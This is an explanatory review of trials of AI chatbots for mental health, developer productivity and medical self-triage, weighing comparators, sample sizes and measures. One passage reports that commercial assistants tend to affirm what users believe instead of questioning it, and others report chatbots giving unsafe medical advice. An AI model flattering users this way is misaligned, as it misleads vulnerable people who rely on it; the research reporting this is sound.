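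According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 95% of those assigned to Therabot sent it messages, and they averaged 260 messages and about six hours of use. Jacobson compares this amount of use to eight therapy sessions, and the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no group with a human therapist, so the second comparison relies on other trials with other patients.

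A trained clinical team also reviewed Therabot's replies after it had sent them, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. The team stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it gave medical advice. If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it displayed a button for calling a crisis line or the emergency services.

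The researchers were testing their own product. Heinz and Jacobson have since founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it to market, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), and further trials in clinics are finishing or about to start.

### Why a waiting list flatters the treatment

A waiting list deals well with one problem. People tend to sign up for a depression study when they feel especially bad, and many of them will feel better two months later whatever they do. Subtracting the waiting list's 4.22 points removes that recovery. The remaining difference still combines several things:

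difference = effect of the therapy + effect of attention and hope + any harm from waiting

Therabot's users got a daily message asking how they were, and they knew they had received the new treatment. Both could make them feel better, or at least report feeling better, even if the conversations didn't help. People on the waiting list may have felt let down, or put off looking for a therapist because they expected to get Therabot soon. Each of these effects would widen the difference between the groups. The researchers tried to keep in touch with both groups equally, which helps even out the attention people received but not their expectations of improving.

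The comparison is still useful to someone who would otherwise get nothing. The head of one English mental health trust told the BBC that waits for psychological therapy there exceed a year, according to National Elf Service. But if most of the benefit comes from attention and hope, a much simpler and safer program might provide it too. To find out, researchers need an active comparator, which is an alternative that takes similar time and that people expect will help them. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where Heinz and Jacobson work, recommends using one in future trials.

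### ChatGPT and group therapy as comparators

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used ChatGPT as the active comparator for ChatMind, an AI therapy app that guides people towards small practical steps. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they enrolled adults who were not in psychiatric treatment, and the analysis included 147 of them. One group had three ChatMind sessions a week. Another talked to ChatGPT, mostly GPT-4o, three times a week about whatever was bothering them. The third group received no intervention and agreed not to use chatbots for psychological help.

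After three weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen more with either chatbot than with no treatment, by 0.47 SD for the therapy app ChatMind and 0.44 SD for ChatGPT. But neither chatbot significantly reduced anxiety, or depression as measured by a second questionnaire. ChatMind did not clearly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from ordinary conversation, or perhaps both groups improved because they expected to. With 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, the trial had 80% power only for differences of about 0.55 SD between the two, so ChatMind could be moderately better or worse. The researchers also recruited partly through a wellness app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and that app's users were probably more open to such tools than most people.

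Reviews that combine several trials also have few active comparators. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 SD compared with no treatment or a minimal one. Only two comparisons were between a chatbot and another conversational program. Their combined result favoured the other programs by 0.17 SD, but the confidence interval (−0.58 to 0.91) is too wide to be useful.

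The reviews disagree even about whether chatbots reduce anxiety. The student review found a reduction of 0.44 SD, while *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined eight studies and found almost none (0.03 SD). The student figure comes from four comparisons, so a few unusual trials could explain the gap.

The most impressive result against an active comparator comes from a trial of 995 distressed university students that ran between April and October 2025. The researchers assigned them to a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. The medical news site ReachMD reports that after 12 weeks, students with the AI had lower anxiety scores than those in group therapy. A lack of human attention can't explain this difference, but convenience might. Students can message a chatbot at any time, but they have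 to attend group therapy in person and speak in front of strangers. The researchers still think AI is "best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

### A year with Rosie

A longer trial with an active comparator found no benefit. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes the trial of Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about maternal health. Between October 2023 and December 2024, Norell and colleagues enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie. The other half joined a book club that sent them a children's book every month, and they could also contact the study staff.

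After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 (confidence interval 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher) and 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7 (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). Rosie also made no detectable difference to emergency visits, check-ups after birth, contraception or sleep.

The intervals rule out an average improvement much above one point, far less than the 3.5 points in the Therabot trial. But few of these participants were depressed at the start. Their median PHQ-9 score was 3, so half of them could have improved by at most three points, even if every symptom had disappeared. The trial is good evidence that giving Rosie to new mothers in general does little for their mood, but it can't show whether Rosie would help a mother with severe depression.

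In the chatbot group, 187 participants (98.4%) asked Rosie at least one question, but this may overstate how much they wanted to use it, because the researchers paid them $0.50 per question, up to $45. Participants who used Rosie more slept half an hour longer and scored 1.63 points higher on the anxiety scale. Neither difference is good evidence that Rosie had an effect, since anxious mothers may have more questions.

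### An app that sends students back to their friends

Other developers aim to prevent distress in people who are not ill. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app with a chatbot called Sunnie that ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Sunnie asks users how they feel, discusses it with them and then suggests an activity, often a social one such as complimenting someone. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list.

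By the sixth week, students with the Flourish app reported more positive feelings than the others, by 0.33 SD. Loneliness fell in both groups but somewhat faster with the app, and students' sense of belonging and resilience rose. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings in general did not change detectably.

The evidence for these gains is fairly weak. Cachia and colleagues tested eight main measures of well-being, and the significant p-values for change over time ranged from 0.020 to 0.047. The simplest correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. The abstract also lists closeness to the community among the significant gains, but the paper's test of closeness to the university was not significant (p = 0.070).

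The students reported how often they used the app. The paper gives an average of 3.49 days a week and describes this as a sign of the app's "intrinsic appeal", but its fortnightly totals work out at about 2.6 days a week. Only 43% of students kept to the recommended two days a week throughout.

Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who also led the 15-minute companion experiments, advises the company and owns shares in it. The three researchers who recruited the students and collected the data had no such interests. The team published its data and code, so others can check the analysis.

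Cachia and colleagues suspect that loneliness fell because Sunnie encouraged students to seek out other people. This would fit the French trial, where daily conversations about personal matters made people lonelier. But the explanation is untested, because no group in the study used a version of Sunnie that talked with students without encouraging them to see others.

### Lasting gains after people stopped using the app

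*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a larger and longer trial in Mexico. In April and May 2025, the researchers recruited 1,964 women with at least mild distress. Half got free access to Mindsurf, a commercial app with a chatbot trained in CBT techniques, a mood diary and guided exercises. The others got access after six months. The researchers declare no financial interest in Mindsurf.

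Over those six months, access to Mindsurf improved mental health by 0.29 SD. *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*, the researchers' summary for the institute RFBerlin (Zijtregtop), reports that the share of women with moderate or worse depression was 12.6 percentage points lower than in the control group, or about one fewer case for every eight women offered the app. Women with Mindsurf also slept better and missed less work, though these results, like those for mental health, are self-reported.

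In the first week 82% of the women opened the app, but fewer than 10% were still active at six months. The women spent an average of about four hours on it in total. The benefits lasted despite this drop in use, which is encouraging because other evidence suggests that the effects of therapy chatbots fade. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an analysis of 18 trials in which benefits peaked at about eight weeks, which is when measurement in the Therabot trial ended, and had disappeared three months after treatment.

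Angelucci and colleagues also randomized how long women had access to the app, a rare direct test of whether extra use helps. Women with six months of access used it 39% more than women with three months, but their mental health was no better. The researchers think users learned habits early, such as breathing exercises and a regular bedtime, and kept them up without the app. The extra access came after most users had lost interest, so the test can't show whether more use in the first few weeks would have helped.

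A company that judged Mindsurf by how often users returned would have considered it a failure. Angelucci and colleagues point out that a company selling subscriptions would also earn little from users who got better and left, so the market may supply too few apps like Mindsurf.

Women given Mindsurf were five percentage points more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month, an increase of about a third, so the app did not replace therapists either. The extra therapy explains little of the overall gain. The control group was on a waiting list, so hope among women given the app and disappointment among those waiting may have inflated the result. The trial also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the guided exercises.

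### Counting the people who get worse

Average symptoms can improve while some users get worse. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* reports a small trial in which the average PHQ-9 score of 15 users fell by 0.67 points, but one woman's score rose from 4 to 12, from few symptoms to moderate depression. This doesn't show that Rosie harmed her, since people also get worse without chatbots. Researchers therefore need to count such cases in both arms, as they did in the UK advice trial.

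The choice of questionnaire also affects what a trial can measure. Angelucci and colleagues used the PHQ-8, which leaves out the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. They report that severe symptoms became up to 27% less common. This is good evidence against widespread harm, but it doesn't by itself show that fewer women were suicidal.

Crises are harder to compare between groups than symptom scores. Therabot's staff found 15 safety concerns by reading users' conversations, but people on the waiting list had no conversations to read, so the trial can't show whether Therabot made crises more or less common. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but they had excluded people in psychiatric treatment and relied on ChatGPT's built-in protections for the group that used it.

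Even a perfect count would miss rare harms in trials of this size. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious crisis in a share p of its users. The chance that a trial with n users sees no case at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of Therabot's 106 users had been harmed, that result would still be compatible with a risk of up to about 2.8%, or one user in 35. For the roughly 980 women offered Mindsurf, the limit would be one in 330. If a chatbot harmed one user in 10,000, a trial the size of Therabot's would have a 99% chance of observing no harm, but 10,000 people would be harmed among 100 million users.

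Such harms also happen without chatbots, which makes it harder to detect any that chatbots cause. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a crisis that normally affects one person in 1,000. The Rosie trial's results were imprecise even for moderate to severe depression, which is much more common. Its estimate was 28% higher with the chatbot, but the interval ran from 30% lower to more than double. Among women who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group also reported 40% more complications (interval 2% to 92%). Norell and colleagues suggest several explanations, including chance and women becoming better at noticing symptoms.

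### Using a general assistant as a therapist

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health probably don't use anything like Therabot. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) invited users of any chatbot to describe how they used it for emotional support, and all 18 people interviewed used general-purpose assistants. That sample is small, but ChatGPT is free and already on many people's phones, while Therabot is still being tested.

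Therabot's results don't carry over to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Its developers trained it for therapy, and CBT often requires a therapist to question what a patient believes, whereas commercial assistants tend to affirm what users believe, as Cheng and colleagues found with quarrels. The Therabot trial also enrolled people with particular symptoms and followed them for eight weeks. Anyone can use ChatGPT for as long as they like, including someone having a psychotic episode. Companies can also change a general assistant's behaviour overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, so the results of even a good trial of one version may not apply to the next.

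Trials of general assistants have found opposite effects on depression. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, the 60 people who talked to ChatGPT became less depressed than those who got nothing. The French trial, which was more than 80 times as large, found an increase in depression. Its size makes it the better guide to what happens to people in general. But Kuta and colleagues recruited people interested in mental well-being and asked them for three conversations a week. People looking for help may benefit more from a chatbot than people whom researchers ask to confide in one every day.

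Supervision would be the hardest part of Therabot to reproduce. When the results came out, Heinz said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Dartmouth repeated the warning in 2026, adding that such systems can endanger people in crisis if no clinician oversees them. A research team could manage 15 safety interventions among 106 people. At the same rate, 100,000 similar users would need about 14,000 interventions over the same period, and each would require someone qualified to notice the user's message and get in touch.

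## AI at work: developers' speed, output and skill

Speed and output seem easier to measure than loneliness or depression, because researchers can time tasks and count how many are finished. Many trials of AI at work have studied software developers, whose work leaves detailed records. Even so, the results conflict, partly because researchers measured different things and AI tools improved faster than researchers could test them.

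### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, ran the best-known of these trials between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects and reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

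Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomized the tasks rather than the developers. Developers could use any AI tool on 136 tasks and none on the other 110. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers earned $150 an hour.

Each developer served as their own control, so a trial with only 16 people could compare 246 tasks. Because the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, they also couldn't appear more productive by splitting one job into three. The researchers measured this ratio:

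change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval +2% to +39%), after adjusting for how hard they had expected each task to be. Almost nobody had predicted this slowdown. The table shows what the trial's results and the various guesses imply for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
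|---|---|
| Measured in the trial | 119 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6). But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even after many hours of using it. One weakness of the trial is that the developers reported their own times, though people who believed AI was helping had no obvious reason to exaggerate how long the AI tasks took.

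In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and they were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that people were accepting slower work because it was easier.

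The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. For example, the developers knew their code so well that AI could offer little help, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up over years on a project. The trial was too small to establish how much each explanation mattered. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, such as small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well have saved time even in early 2025.

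### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete a whole task by editing files and running tests on their own.

The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR (2026) distrusted the figures mainly because many developers no longer wanted to be in a control group.

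Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The trial therefore missed the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of them. The trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop using it has a similar gap in its sample.

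Those who did take part held back some of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest:

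all ten tasks: 20 hours without AI, 15 with it, a saving of 25%

after withholding four of the tasks that AI speeds up: 12 hours without AI, 11 with it, a saving of 8%

The 8% is a fair estimate for the six tasks the developer submitted, because the coin flip came after submission, but it doesn't describe the developer's work as a whole. Attrition, where people abandon tasks after the coin flip, is a separate problem. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the slowest ones, the tasks left in the control arm would be quicker on average, and AI would look less useful than it was.

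Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. A developer might spend five minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and spend ten minutes checking the result. The task takes 55 minutes in total but 15 minutes of the developer's attention. Developers who worked this way told METR that they struggled to report their time.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The blogger TFD (2026) attempted a rough estimate in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The speed-up was 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the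 ones that AI helped most, the overall speed-up would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a high figure, so this is not a best guess, but it suggests that selection could hide a good deal of the speed-up.

### Coding ability in late 2026

The slowdown is now a historical result because models have since improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, while the first trial was running, the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

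Tools this capable probably no longer slow experienced developers down. But the time horizon is measured on tasks with answers that researchers can check, and most jobs also include work that is harder to score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Trials with people therefore remain useful, because a model that excels at coding tests can still leave a person with a lot to fix.

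### Measuring speed some other way

METR lists six alternatives to its old design. It could run shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, so that more people would agree to work without AI. It could set everyone the same task, so that they couldn't choose what to submit. It could also randomize developers, with each one using AI for everything or for nothing. That would prevent people from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would lose statistical power because developers differ so much. The remaining options are to study records of how developers use AI, improve questionnaires, and test agents working alone.

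METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. It used GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, then divided that estimate by the time the staff had spent. The staff appeared to finish their tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI, depending on the person. The person at the top of that range usually had more than two agents running at once.

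METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. Someone who codes at four times the normal speed for four hours and spends another four in meetings does 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in eight, so they are 2.5 times as productive overall. People also use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher has an agent build a chart that nobody needed, the transcript will show hours of saved work even though the researcher gained very little.

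METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked at the public work of two people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value and concluded that both had overstated it. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

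The early-2025 trial remains the only one METR knows of that compared felt and measured gains for the same people doing the same work. Felt gains were about 40 percentage points higher than measured gains. Companies should therefore not treat their staff's answers about whether AI saves time as measurements. Researchers can't correct every later survey by subtracting 40 points, though, because the tools and the tasks have changed.

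METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This comparison is useful to an employer deciding whether to pay for the newer model, but it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI, and it covers only one task.

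It is hard to find a control group for a whole company. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

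### Counting finished work

Employers tend to care about how much work gets done, which the largest trials have measured instead of time. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, giving a random subset access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as developers type. Copilot went on general sale in June 2022 and the researchers first reported their results in 2024, so they tested tools much weaker than today's agents.

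On average, developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft but by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

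These results are easier to reconcile with METR's slowdown than they seem. METR's 16 developers were senior, and senior developers gained least from Copilot. The studies also used different measures. Developers with AI may make more pull requests because they get more done, or because they divide the same work into smaller pieces. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish. Counting lines would have suggested a large gain in productivity. Some of the extra lines may have been worthwhile, such as additional tests, but a line count can't show that.

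Customer support has a more meaningful measure of output, because resolving an issue helps the customer. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied a company that gave its support agents an AI assistant, built on an early GPT-3 model, which suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and novices improved the most. The study was not randomized. The company introduced the assistant in stages, and the researchers compared agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. If managers started with teams that were about to improve anyway, the comparison would overstate the assistant's effect.

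*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 23 studies of programming and found an average productivity gain of 0.33 SD (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). Effects were smaller in companies and open-source projects than in controlled experiments. The average mixes completion times with counts of code changes and lines of code. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, though a typical study used five. Two studies that both report a productivity gain from AI may therefore have measured entirely different things.

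### Learning a new tool with AI

None of these measures shows whether workers are getting better at their jobs. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. The research came from Anthropic, but the chatbot in the trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps programs do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half could ask the chatbot for help, and it could write the complete solution. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible. Afterwards, all the programmers took a quiz on Trio without AI.

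Participants who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower than the control group on a 27-point test, a difference of 0.74 SD. Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

In the main trial, AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. With 26 people per arm, it had 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.78 SD. Four people in the control group also ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI reduced completion time by 1.11 SD. Shen and Tamkin then noticed that people without AI were losing time on basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so they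 added hints for the main trial. The time AI saves thus depends partly on how much other help the control group gets.

The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
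| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked the chatbot only about concepts took less than three minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and they scored much higher. The groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the Turkish high school. Unlike the pupils there, these programmers rated their own learning lower if they had used AI.

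Shen and Tamkin also struggled to keep the control group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the control group used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, even after strict warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. In METR's early 2025 trial, researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. Hidden use of AI in a control group would tend to shrink both the measured time saving and any measured loss of skill.

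Other evidence on skill is mixed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomized how much it cost people to get AI help with logic puzzles. Those who could get it cheaply improved less afterwards than people without AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In customer support, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that when the AI assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes. They may have learned from its suggestions, since support agents read each suggested reply and decide whether to send it, whereas programmers can paste in working code without reading it.

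### Who gains when work gets faster

The number of finished tasks mainly measures what the employer wants. If a salaried developer completes 26% more tasks, the company gets the extra work, and the developer benefits only if the company pays more, shortens the working day or assigns more interesting tasks. None of these trials tested whether AI raised anyone's pay.

Completion time is a closer measure of the worker's own interest, but how close depends on how they are paid. Tasks in METR's first trial took two hours on average, and a 19% slowdown adds about 23 minutes to a two-hour task. A freelancer who charges a fixed price per job loses that time. METR's developers earned an hourly rate, so the delay did not reduce their pay, and some of them found the work less tiring. A developer paid by the hour could reasonably prefer the slower tool, though the client could reasonably object.

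Employers want staff who can spot mistakes in AI-written code, which is Shen and Tamkin's main argument for preserving these skills. But employers have less reason than programmers to give up speed for skill, because a programmer who understands Trio can take that knowledge to another company. The conflict between speed and learning is sharpest for beginners, who gain the most output from AI and have the most left to learn. Knowing a particular library is becoming less valuable as models get better at writing and checking code, but junior programmers still have to pass interviews and notice when an agent has misunderstood the job.

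In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats the figure as weak evidence of the tools' value, partly because employers, rather than workers, receive most of the value of faster work. It suggests asking employers the same question, and actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month so that their answers have consequences.

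## Medical, financial and business decisions made with a chatbot

People also use chatbots to decide whether to see a doctor, which fund to buy or how to run a shop. Researchers can test medical decisions with invented cases for which doctors have agreed on the right answer beforehand, and they can calculate whether one investment beats another. Business decisions usually have no right answer known in advance, so researchers have to wait and see how much money people make.

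### Ten invented patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the medical decisions of 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

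Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose between looking after themselves, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions they based this choice on. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

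When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. People in the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that they named one a little less than half the time. They chose the right care about as often as the chatbot users.

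The choice of care matters more than the name of the condition, because someone who gets to hospital in time doesn't need to know what is wrong with them. The chatbots made no detectable difference to how often participants chose the right care. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne warns that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". Some of the conversations support her warning, but people who used a search engine chose the wrong care about as often as those who used a chatbot. The models alone also chose the wrong care in more than 40% of cases, so participants could have followed their advice perfectly and still made many mistakes.

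### How the right answer got lost

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, and needs emergency care. Two participants described this case to GPT-4o in very similar words, mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The other left this out, and GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean says in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

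Sudden onset is a warning sign, so GPT-4o had some reason to treat the two messages differently. But a doctor who heard about the stiff neck would have asked how quickly the pain began. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those.

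Even when a chatbot named a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their answers. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

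With GPT-4o, at best about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition named it. If the chatbot tells the student that his headache could come from migraine, tension or meningitis, he has little basis for choosing between them, and he may stay at home if he settles on migraine. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants named in their answers, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly more than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

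Participants who used GPT-4o made no better decisions than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical questions.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. These scores were poor predictors of how well people using the models would do. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right.

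An exam question supplies the symptoms a doctor would otherwise have to ask about and offers a short list of answers, so it tests medical knowledge. In the Oxford trial, the models mostly had that knowledge, but they didn't get the necessary facts from users or make clear which suggestion to take seriously.

Simulated patients did not closely reproduce the results of human participants, although they seem realistic and are much cheaper. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use plain language and not to draw on medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both higher than the human rates. They also struggled with different scenarios than the humans did. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better on one scenario than on another at choosing care,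 human participants did only about two to three points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. Ten scenarios are too few to measure these relationships precisely, but the margins of error rule out a close match.

The simulated patients were also too alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. Real people would describe the student's headache in different ways, and some would forget to say that it was sudden.

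### Newer models and real symptoms

All three models are more than two years old, and current ones have much more medical knowledge. More knowledge alone can't close the gap in naming conditions, because the old models could already identify a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Closing it would require better questions and clearer answers from the models. Newer models may well provide both, but no published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with 2026 models.

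The participants also weren't ill. They were paid £2.25 to describe symptoms they had read about. Someone with a real pain in their side can say exactly where it hurts and has more reason to keep asking questions. But they may be frightened, and they don't have a doctor's written summary of their symptoms. It's hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

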